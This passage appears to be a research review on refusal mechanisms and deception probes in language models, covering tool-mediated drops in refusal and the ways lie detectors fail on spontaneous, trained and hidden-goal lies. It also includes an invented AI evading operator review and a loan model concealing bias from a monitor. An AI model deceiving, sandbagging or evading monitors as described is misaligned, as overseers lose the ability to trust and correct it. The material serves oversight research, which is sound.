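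Giving a model tools has a similar effect. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open models responded to the same harmful requests in conversation and when they could act through software tools. Refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower when the models had tools and were told to use them. Rates also fell in all eight models when they could see the tools but were told to reply in prose.

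The models still represented harm. Harmfulness directions derived from conversations distinguished harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, and directions derived from tool requests scored 0.73 to 0.94 on conversations. But the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, and partly different neurons contributed to them. In the seven models that use all their parameters on every token, ablating the most important neurons for one setting weakened the harm signal there more than ablating the most important neurons for the other. Rodríguez and colleagues did not consistently find this separation among attention heads.

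The step from harmfulness to refusal changed too. At the same level of the harm signal, models refused less often when they had tools. Among the third of requests with the weakest signal, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. This doesn't necessarily mean there is a second refusal mechanism. If the imaginary model that refuses when A + B is greater than 5 also subtracted 3 whenever tools were present, it would need a stronger harm signal to refuse but would still make a single decision. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers used a language model to judge conversations but judged tool use by checking which tools the model called.

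### Could steering make separate mechanisms look like one?

Much of this evidence is consistent with many different causes triggering refusal through one shared signal. Representations of harm vary with the category of harm, the setting and the language, while the refusal signal varies less. If this is right, a monitor for refusal would work best by reading the shared signal.

Steering is weaker evidence for the funnel than it seems. Adding a direction shows that it can cause refusal, but natural refusals may arise in a different way. In the phishing network, switching on either unit triggers the flag, so a researcher who tried only this would find two perpendicular directions with identical effects, much as Joad and colleagues did. The researcher would be wrong to infer that emails flagged for a misspelled bank name depend on the unit for password requests.

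Strong steering can also push activations outside the range that ordinary prompts produce. Under moderate steering, which is closer to normal operation, the directions for safety and non-safety requests had different effects on harmless prompts.

Removal is a better test because it acts on refusals that the model produces by itself. But a direction averaged over many kinds of request can remove parts of several mechanisms at once, which makes them look like one. Self-repair can also make one mechanism look like several.

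There is good evidence that a shared signal controls refusals of harmful requests in the open models tested so far, most of which are small by current standards. The evidence is weaker for refusals that occur because the model lacks the knowledge, information or ability it needs. These refusals depend on the shared signal to some extent, but nobody has shown that they all require it.

Son and colleagues have tested their refusal directions mainly by adding them, but their matched prompts would suit a more direct test. A researcher could take the shared component from the run on each answerable question and patch it into the run on the matching question that the model refuses. If this stopped safety and knowledge refusals equally often, both would depend on the shared component. If knowledge refusals mostly continued, the model would have another way to produce them.

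## Do probes find one kind of deception or several?

Different kinds of deception seem to share part of an internal signal, but a probe fitted to one kind often does badly on another. Sometimes it ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. These failures could mean that deception has several mechanisms, or that the probe learned a *spurious cue*, something that accompanied lying in its training data but doesn't elsewhere. Experiments from 2026 suggest that spurious cues explain many of the failures, though probably not all.

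### How to build an instruction-pair probe

The best-known design is the *instruction-pair probe*, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others tested on deception in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, built theirs in the same way:

1. Take a factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply after a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person. Then insert the same sentence after a prompt that tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one.
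3. Record the activations h at each token of the reply, except for the last five. The recording stops around "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which prompt the model had: probability of the dishonest prompt = σ(w·h + b), where w is the probe's direction and σ turns the score into a probability.
5. Score a new reply by averaging over its tokens.

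The words of the reply are the same in both versions, so the probe can only use the instruction's effect on the activations. Its training label therefore records whether the model had a dishonest instruction, not whether it lied. The method assumes that a model's activations are similar when it deceives without being told to and when it follows an instruction to deceive.

### Strong results and false alarms

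The assumption held up well in the first tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's probes reached AUCs above 0.96 on scenarios such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a capability test.

The original study's headline figures included a probe that reportedly caught 96% of lies in role-playing scenarios, at a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the released code set the threshold differently from the published description. When they used the described method, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so the probe's AUC stays the same.

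The probes also flag some honest text. Natarajan and colleagues found that their probes flagged harmless fiction, and they cite earlier work in which similar probes seemed to separate factual recall from creative writing. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) wrote honest examples that share surface features with deception. Goldowsky-Dill's probes raised false alarms on sarcasm, recitation, translation and personas with constraints.

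One false alarm suggests that the probe might react when a model goes against its instructions, even if the model is telling the truth. A prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, which went against its instructions, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive.

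### Two thousand probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. They then measured how much of the variance in AUC each choice explained. The prompt pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

The researchers then wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception from a taxonomy published in 1991, which includes white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. For a white lie, the honest prompt asks for a plain answer even if it is mildly negative, and the dishonest prompt asks for a pleasant falsehood. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies:

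| Dataset | AUC with the default prompts | AUC with the best of the 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe, which Natarajan and colleagues chose on a small validation sample, averaged 0.721, only 0.032 above the default. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gained 0.108 over the default. They conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that an organization should choose probes for the kind of deception it worries about most.

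The 70.6% figure does little to support this conclusion, because the choice of prompts could explain just as much of the variance if a single prompt pair were best for every kind of deception. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that all of these probes are evaluated on the same fixed data, so the variance comes from the fitted probes and not from changes in the model. Heterogeneity requires that *different* prompts work best on different datasets, and the table contains the evidence for that.

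The researchers also trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly, but each probe could have relied on any cue that worked in its own dataset. The best taxonomy probes closed only about a third of the gap between the default probe and these dataset-specific probes.

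### How much of the gain comes from picking the winner?

The probe that scores highest on a dataset may do so by chance. Suppose 16 probes perform no better than chance on a dataset with 100 honest and 100 deceptive replies, and their errors are independent. The best of the 16 will have an AUC of about 0.57 on average. With 27 replies of each kind, the size of the smallest dataset here, that rises to about 0.64. The real probes often give similar results, which reduces this effect, but some of the 0.108 must be due to chance.

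To check this, Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. The differences between probes are therefore largely real, but the ranks don't measure how much of the gain in AUC would remain on held-out data. A spurious cue present throughout a dataset would also help the same probe in both halves.

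Lying under pressure shows the largest gain in AUC, from 0.374 with the default probe to 0.697 with the best of the 16 probes. The best probe's prompt pair contrasts telling an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer, which matches the scenario well, and the same probe won in nine of ten random splits. But 0.374 is below chance, so the default probe's scores did contain information with the sign reversed, which is a different problem from having no information. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.626, and the best probe improves on that by only 0.071. Most of the gain therefore comes from correcting the sign, though nobody would have known in advance to do so.

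Tests on synthetic data avoid the problem of picking the best probe after seeing the results. For each of the 16 kinds of deception, the researchers generated scenarios in which they told the model either to engage in it or not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of the 16 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with the three expected by chance. So knowing the kind of deception in advance helps somewhat. On several of these datasets, including evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many other probes also did well, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a shared signal. Because the synthetic replies came from explicit instructions, a matching probe might detect the instruction to bluff, for example, rather than the bluff itself.

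The probes' scores on individual replies suggest that the 16 probes detect fewer than 16 distinct signals. Six of them, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. Six others, including those for concealment and overt lies, formed a looser group with an average correlation of 0.53. Three more formed another group, and the probe for counterfeit evidence didn't belong to any group.

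Cooney and colleagues tried these more varied prompts on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. Median accuracy fell from 0.84 with the original prompts to 0.81 with the varied ones. The varied prompts helped on some models and hurt on others. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on its predecessor, Qwen 3.5 27B. These results make it doubtful that better prompts alone produce a better general detector. They don't refute the advice to match a probe to a threat, because the test used one broad mixture of lies.

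### Training on different kinds of lies

Most of the datasets above use prompts that push the model to lie. *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Kieron Kretschmar and others, includes a wider range of lies and sorts them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about, such as the world or the model itself. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors performed close to chance in many of its settings.

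Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, investigated whether a different layer, a more flexible probe or different training lies would help. They trained probes on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, using direct fabrications from a dataset called DolusChat. They then tested the probes on four parts of the benchmark. One probe was an ordinary linear one. Another was quadratic, which means that it could also use products of pairs of activations:

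f(h) = w·h + hᵀWh + b

For comparison, they trained another probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. Each cell gives the AUCs at 20% and 66% of the model's depth.

| What the model lies about | Linear | Quadratic | Trained on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, when told to convince the user | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
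| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The quadratic probe was no better overall than the linear one, so a lack of flexibility probably isn't the main problem. On Gemma 2 27B, sparse autoencoder features gave about the same results as ordinary activations. The gap in the last column is large enough to matter, although the comparison is a little unfair. Those probes used activations from after a follow-up question about deception, while the linear and quadratic probes averaged activations over the reply itself.

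The type of lie in the training data affected the results, but no type was consistently best. At the shallower layer, training on exaggerations worked best for the first test set, fabrications for the third and omissions for the fourth. For the second, leaving DolusChat out worked best. The rankings changed at the deeper layer, and a mixture of all three types was never best.

The AUC of 0.13 in the last row means that the linear probe almost always scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of hazardous knowledge. But the probe may have learned to detect rule-breaking instead of deception. In DolusChat, a lie breaks the rules a model normally follows. When someone with harmful plans asks a model whether it knows how to do something dangerous, safety training discourages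 the honest reply, so the lie ("I don't know") is the reply that follows the rules. A probe for rule-breaking would therefore be right about DolusChat and wrong about this test set, even if the model represented the two lies identically.

The wrong answers in the multiple-choice set may actually come from a different mechanism. When Goel and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on similar questions, its wrong answers came partly from a refusal feature that kept it from retrieving the right option. If Mistral does something similar, these "lies" are closer to refusals, and we shouldn't expect a probe for fabrication to detect them.

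### A cue that predicts lying in only one place

Jayabahu shows how a probe can fail completely even though the model retains the information the probe is meant to read. In the game used to test this, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma 2 9B for playing this way until it lied to every rival in the test. Jayabahu then fitted a probe for the secret bit using conversations with allies.

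With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could learn to track either one. With a rival, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer will get every rival conversation backwards. The probe's AUC with rivals was 0.006 at the final layer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

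The second probe was fitted on about twice as many examples, including labeled lies, which a monitor's designer may not have. It may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt instead of something the model had computed. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, so it wasn't just detecting a copy from the prompt. Jayabahu argues that a result like the AUC of 0.374 for lying under pressure does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth, but doesn't claim that this kind of ambiguity caused that result.

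Fitting a new probe for each condition can also make deception look more varied than it is. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 differently worded instructions to play the game. When each wording had its own probe, AUCs with rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which looks like several mechanisms. But a single probe fitted on a fifteenth wording scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, both probes were perfect with allies, but with rivals the wording's own probe scored 0.080 and the single probe scored 0.986.

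von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for such cues. They had three models answer questions as flat-earthers, medieval physicians and 13 other characters who deny established facts, and paired each false answer with the model's true answer as an ordinary assistant. In this form, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the character's system prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the *same* character prompt.

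A further test set true answers against obedience. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the model's reply is either "(13)", which is true but disobeys, or "[11]", which is false but obeys. These are the AUCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
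| Instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the obedience test, the first four probes mostly tracked obedience instead of truth. When both answers followed the character prompt, the true one also went against the instructions, but the DolusChat and simple-facts probes still ranked most answers correctly. The instruction-pair probe did badly on both tests. If it tracks obedience, that would explain why a probe of this kind flagged the honest Boeing spokesperson, and could explain much of the reversed score for lying under pressure. The DolusChat probe's score of 0.032 also fits the idea that Moustafa and colleagues' probes detected rule-breaking. However, the DolusChat probe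 did well with the character prompts, and the two studies used different models.

The last probe, von Klinski and colleagues' own, is an ordinary linear probe on a single layer, trained on data similar to that of the probe above it. The researchers mainly added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, and inserted both right and wrong replies after them. The model and the type of probe stayed the same, and the new training data was enough to find a common signal for falsehood, so the earlier failures on these tests don't show that the model lacked one.

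The new probe was bound to pass the obedience test, because the researchers designed its training data to remove obedience as a cue. Its success with the 15 characters is better evidence. But the probe detects statements that contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so it doesn't cover omissions or misleading truths. There are probably more cues to find. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar ones, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

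### Instructed, spontaneous and trained deception

Researchers can easily instruct a model to lie, but a monitor has to catch lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared these two kinds of lies in Llama 3.1 70B. Some system prompts told the model to be honest or deceptive. Others only described a situation with an incentive to deceive, and a language model judged whether the reply was honest. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of lies the probe flags and the share of honest replies it does not flag.

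| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better than those trained on instructed deception, partly because spontaneous deception is harder to detect. When each probe was tested on the other kind of deception, the spontaneous probe kept 98% of the accuracy of a probe trained on that kind, and the instructed probe kept 96%. Spurious cues may explain some of the remaining difference. In the instructed data, the system prompt alone reveals whether a reply is deceptive, so a probe can learn to recognize the prompt.

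The difference was much larger when the probes had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on instructed deception identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, though they correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

Luikham also compared the average direction of deception in the instructed and spontaneous settings. Over the reply tokens, the cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. The two kinds of deception therefore share a substantial component in this model, but also differ substantially.

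Lies that come from training are a third case. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide something about themselves, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only lies in which the model's written reasoning indicated that the denial was false, though such evidence of belief is never conclusive. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, close to chance. Its AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted the data.

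The instruction-pair probe was also near chance when the original models, without any fine-tuning, kept the user's gender secret because of a system prompt. Fine-tuning can't have caused that failure, so the probe's near-chance result on the fine-tuned models is weak evidence that trained lies use another mechanism. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secret but a median of only 0.65 on the fine-tuned models. This drop is better evidence that training changed something the probe relied on.

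### Detecting deception and controlling it

Luikham found that the best token position for steering deception was not the best for detecting it. Directions from the last token of the prompt, just before the reply, were the most effective for steering, but a probe at that position was poor at predicting which prompts would lead to spontaneous deception (AUC 0.60). Probes worked best on the reply itself. This suggests that a probe's direction is not the mechanism of deception, because if it were, the best direction for detecting lies should also be the best for causing and preventing them.

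Although spontaneous deception gave better probes, instructed deception usually gave better steering directions. On prompts that gave the model an incentive to lie but no instruction to do so, adding the instructed direction for fabrication raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission on the same prompts, the spontaneous direction was slightly stronger.

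Subtracting a direction also worked across settings. Among the few incentive prompts that had led to fabrication, subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of replies honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so a sizable part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The effective directions from the two settings were nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity was 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission). As with refusal, very different directions can push a model toward the same behavior, but this doesn't show that the model uses all of them without intervention.

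Jayabahu found the same difference between reading and steering in the game with allies and rivals. In a Gemma 2 9B model that followed instructions to lie, steering with the accurate probe's direction varied the share of truthful answers to rivals from 37% to 52% when the secret bit was 1. Steering with the direction of the probe fitted only on allies, whose predictions were reversed for rivals, varied it from 16% to 93%, plausibly because that direction is closer to the answer the model is about to give. A monitor and an intervention may therefore need different directions, and a probe that steers poorly can still be a useful monitor.

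### One probe for many lies

If spurious cues cause most transfer failures, broader training data should help, because fewer of those cues will predict lying throughout the data. The results so far mostly support this. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on flattering lies and on true and false statements that followed a prompt to play a dishonest person. A single probe trained on all these domains did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single domain. Training on Moustafa and colleagues' mixture of lies did not help, but the mixture contained only 1,000 examples and none of the kinds of lie in the test sets.

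For the largest test, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026, *Telling FIBS*) collected 163,016 conversations from 28 families of falsehoods, including lies in games, lies under pressure and false reports about the use of tools. In almost all of these conversations, something in the text or common knowledge reveals the lie. They trained several types of probe on this data and tested them on lies that nobody could detect from the conversation alone.

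On politically sensitive questions, where models developed in China often give false answers, all four types of probe had AUCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Another test used eight models fine-tuned to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, about 0.82 for the two with a secret belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately did badly at math. The last figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, so the model may not have been aware of its goal before that.

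These results make it unlikely that every kind of lie has its own unrelated trace. But they don't show that all lies share one mechanism, because a probe trained on many kinds of lie can combine several signals, just as a probe on the phishing network can weight both units. The most flexible of these probes is a small transformer, which could learn a separate rule for each kind of lie.

The researchers also often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". This question could lead the model to assess its own answer, and it might do so through one mechanism even if several mechanisms produced the original lies. On the models with hidden goals, comparing the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" detected lies about as well as the most flexible probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. To test whether the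 original lies share a mechanism, researchers would have to compare probes that read only the original answer, before any question about honesty.

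## Should every deception leave the same internal trace?

Deceptions probably don't all leave the same internal trace. A model that has learned to answer "No" whenever someone asks if it is misaligned can mislead people without planning anything, and this habit need not share a mechanism with a planned lie. The disagreement is about *strategic deception*, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome. There is a good argument that strategic deception requires a model to keep track of the truth it is hiding. The argument that all strategic deception shares a signal of the act of deceiving is weaker, and researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test it.

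### Intentions and algorithms

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, distinguish two ways to describe a model. An *intentional* description treats it as an agent with beliefs and desires, as in "the model wants the user to think the code is safe". An *algorithmic* description gives the steps that produce the output, such as which attention heads copy which words. Calling a model strategically deceptive is an intentional description, because it applies only if the model's actions depend on something like beliefs about what others think and how they will react. Directions, features and circuits are algorithmic, so building a deception detector from them requires an assumption about how the two kinds of description relate.

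Angelou and Smith follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. They don't claim that models really have beliefs. Some philosophers think a belief requires a corresponding internal structure. If they are right, a model that deceives must contain a structure for each belief involved. On Dennett's view it might not, so whether deception leaves a trace is an empirical question.

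Detection is easiest when one internal variable matches one intentional state, which Angelou and Smith call a *simple correspondence*. The refusal direction comes close, since its value can stand in for "the model has decided to refuse". Angelou and Smith see no reason to expect a simple correspondence for every intentional state, and describe several alternatives.

### Alternatives to a single variable

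Deception could consist of simpler states, each with its own variable. Angelou and Smith's candidates are a model of the world, a model of itself, a model of the user, long-term goals and the ability to hide its reasoning.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how a detector could use such a component. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Some of the lies and some of the honest denials are the same sentence, "I do not know the answer", so they can't be distinguished by their wording. The researchers put the same scripted denial after questions a model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then compared the activations. The resulting *knowledge direction* separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, barely did so on a third, and failed on the fourth.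 Directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play mostly responded to the wording of a denial. For this kind of lie, then, looking for knowledge was often more useful than looking for deception. However, the lies and honest denials answered different questions, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the type of question.

A detector also has to combine the components, which can be harder than finding them. Suppose a = 1 if a model affirms a claim and 0 if it denies it, and b = 1 if the model represents the claim as true and 0 if it represents it as false. The model lies when a and b differ. A linear probe that reads only these two variables computes

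score = w₁a + w₂b + c

The two lies score w₁ + c and w₂ + c, while the two honest answers score c and w₁ + w₂ + c. Both pairs add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so the probe can't score both lies above both honest answers. If a linear probe does separate them without using another cue, the model must have computed something that depends on whether a and b match.

A model could also represent one state in several ways. Angelou and Smith imagine a network that represents a fact in three slightly different ways, either because it uses different algorithms for different phrasings of a question or because it keeps redundant copies. These would be cases of mechanistic heterogeneity or parallel mechanisms at the level of beliefs. A lie detector that compares the model's answer with only one version of the fact could then fail when a question is phrased differently.

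Deception would be hardest to detect if the model had no separate variable for it. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. If it prefers move A to move B because A led to better positions in a very deep search, its reasons may not be represented in any part smaller than the whole system. The paper also describes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another piece behind it. A program may play such attacks so often that opponents learn to expect them, without having any variable for "discovered attack", because the search can arrive at each one separately.

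Smith acknowledges that the program must still contain a variable for the move it chooses, but reading that variable would only reveal a move the opponent is about to see anyway. The example shows only that a system can behave in a regular, purposeful way without an internal variable for the pattern. Smith doesn't expect to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

Angelou and Smith compare the search for such a variable to a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organized, and deception might similarly lie in how a model's parts work together.

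### Objections and replies

A commenter on Angelou and Smith's post objected that researchers can make progress on particular states without a general theory of how intentions relate to algorithms. The commenter argued that researchers can already detect some cases in which a model represents one thing as true and says another, and that even if a state has no neat description, it would help to know that only half of the network is involved. Smith replied that simple correspondences may well exist for some states, but that too many research plans assume they always do. Angelou added that even if every dangerous state had a simple correspondence, researchers might not find it before models could carry out a deceptive plan.

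The commenter then proposed a way around the problem:

1. "The model believes X" has a simple correspondence.
2. A detector can therefore flag cases in which the model believes X and says the opposite.
3. These cases include all intentional lies.
4. All strategic deception involves intentional lying, so a model that never lies intentionally is not strategically deceptive.

Smith doubted the first step. It may hold for "Paris is the capital of France" but is less likely to hold for "this safeguard is adequate" or "I can't find any security flaws in this program". A detector would also have to work out which belief each sentence is about. Smith questioned the last step too, because someone can say whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true.

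Misleading truths are another problem for the last step. A model can mislead without stating anything false, for example by reporting the nine tests its program passed and omitting the one it failed. A follow-up question could address this, such as whether the model left out anything the user would want to know. Answering "no" would be a lie, which a lie detector could check for. This makes the commenter's plan much stronger, but it works only if the model represents the omission as something the user would want to know.

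Another commenter expected partial solutions to have great practical value. Smith conceded that the post's claims may have been too confident, and that a supervised probe for one behavior might not need a theory of intentions. But the people who train the probe still have to decide which examples are lies, which requires knowing what the model believes.

### Deception from ordinary abilities

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (2023) argues that a model can deceive without having a deceptive part. If misleading people would help a system reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at finding useful facts may find and exploit it through abilities that are harmless elsewhere.

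Soares illustrates this with an invented AI that plans biology experiments for a laboratory run by people. It has learned in training to block thoughts about deceiving its operators. It notices that long instructions lead to long delays, which it has also learned to avoid. The delays come from the operators reviewing the instructions, but the AI can't think directly about evading review. So it uses its usual troubleshooting methods, which turn the problem into an abstract graph where some nodes represent operators and the edge weights represent how carefully they check. A general search method then finds a solution, which is to wait for a certain weekday and send a dozen small requests before the long one. The AI has now evaded review, although none of its steps looked deceptive by itself.

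The block on deceptive thoughts did not trigger because it had never operated on abstract graphs. Extending the block to such graphs might also damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic. Soares calls the story implausible in its details and concludes only that training a model to avoid known forms of deceptive thinking does not necessarily stop it from deceiving.

The story is a better argument against a *common* trace than against any trace at all. The AI still represents how carefully each operator checks its work, but in a format that the block doesn't recognize. A detector that could read the graph might reveal that the plan depends on when the operators are least careful.

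*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes evolving organisms that misled the person overseeing them. The organisms were under pressure to replicate, and the oversight only imperfectly tracked what the overseer wanted. None of them had a deceptive thought that a monitor could have found. Watching for the specific outcome the overseer wanted to prevent eventually worked. The case shows that selection can produce misleading behavior without planning, but not that a model could carry out a flexible deceptive plan without representing what it needs to hide.

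Al Zami and colleagues cite the suggestion that a language model could also deceive by switching to a persona that doesn't know the truth, in which case "no persona is ever lying". A detector would then have to identify the switch instead of the false statement.

### Why strategic deception might need a common trace

The deception team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, argues the opposite in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026). They accept that a model could learn to deny by reflex that it is misaligned. But a model that deceives only when it won't get caught, or invents plausible excuses for suspicious behavior, has to keep its story consistent across many situations. They argue that this probably requires strong, consistent representations of the truth it is concealing and of the fact that it is deceiving, which a detector could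 read.

There is a strong argument that a deceptive model must have information about the truth it conceals. Suppose a model has put a bug in a program and is hiding it from a reviewer. If the bug were in a different function, the model would have to steer the reviewer away from that function instead. Its replies therefore depend on where the bug is, so it must have information about the location when it writes them. But the model may not represent every concealed truth in the same way. The location of a bug and a secret goal might have nothing in common that a single direction could detect.

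The argument that the model must represent its own deceiving is weaker. The model might only predict that the user will stop the project after learning about the bug, then choose the reply with the best predicted result. It would need the concealed fact, a model of the user and a preference among outcomes, but it might not need a variable for "I am deceiving", just as the chess program needs none for "discovered attack". A detector that reads only the concealed truth would also raise false alarms, because a model that protects a customer's medical records has to keep track of hidden information too, even if it openly says that it can't share them.

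Smith and colleagues agree that strategic deception could have a common mechanism, and argue that in 2025 models it mostly did. Those models struggled to carry out a complicated deceptive plan without writing it down in their reasoning, where anyone could read it. Smith and colleagues warn that this may change as models learn to do more without writing, or to write in ways a monitor can't read. They expect simpler deception to have many separate mechanisms.

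FAR.AI's team also expects the trace to survive ordinary training, because entirely new representations are hard to learn late in training and suppressing existing ones makes a model less capable. This partly answers the worry that a model will learn to evade a probe, but not Soares's objection, which involves an imaginary AI that combines representations it already has. The team acknowledges that a probe may pick out the wrong representation and generalize badly.

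### What counts as an example

To settle the dispute by experiment, researchers would need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have any. A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner will believe. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe. Only the bluff is strategic, but the dog's behavior could look just as cunning. A useful test of whether the dog is being strategic is whether it gives up when its owner is plainly skeptical.

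A model that summarized loan applications was rewarded in training for decisions that favored certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavored groups more critically, which passed the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the reason for its decisions, or it may simply have acquired a habit of describing some people more harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely. One could test this by telling the model that the monitor now also checks for harsh language. The model should then change its method if it was planning to conceal the reason, but continue using harsh language if it was following a habit.

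A benchmark can also mistake role-play for deception. A prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks if everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered that the facility was "100% secure". MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts the prompt. But Gemini also wrote stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", as if it were writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, its most common guesses included AI safety researchers. If Gemini was writing a story, a deception detector would be right not to flag the answer, but MASK would count this as a miss.

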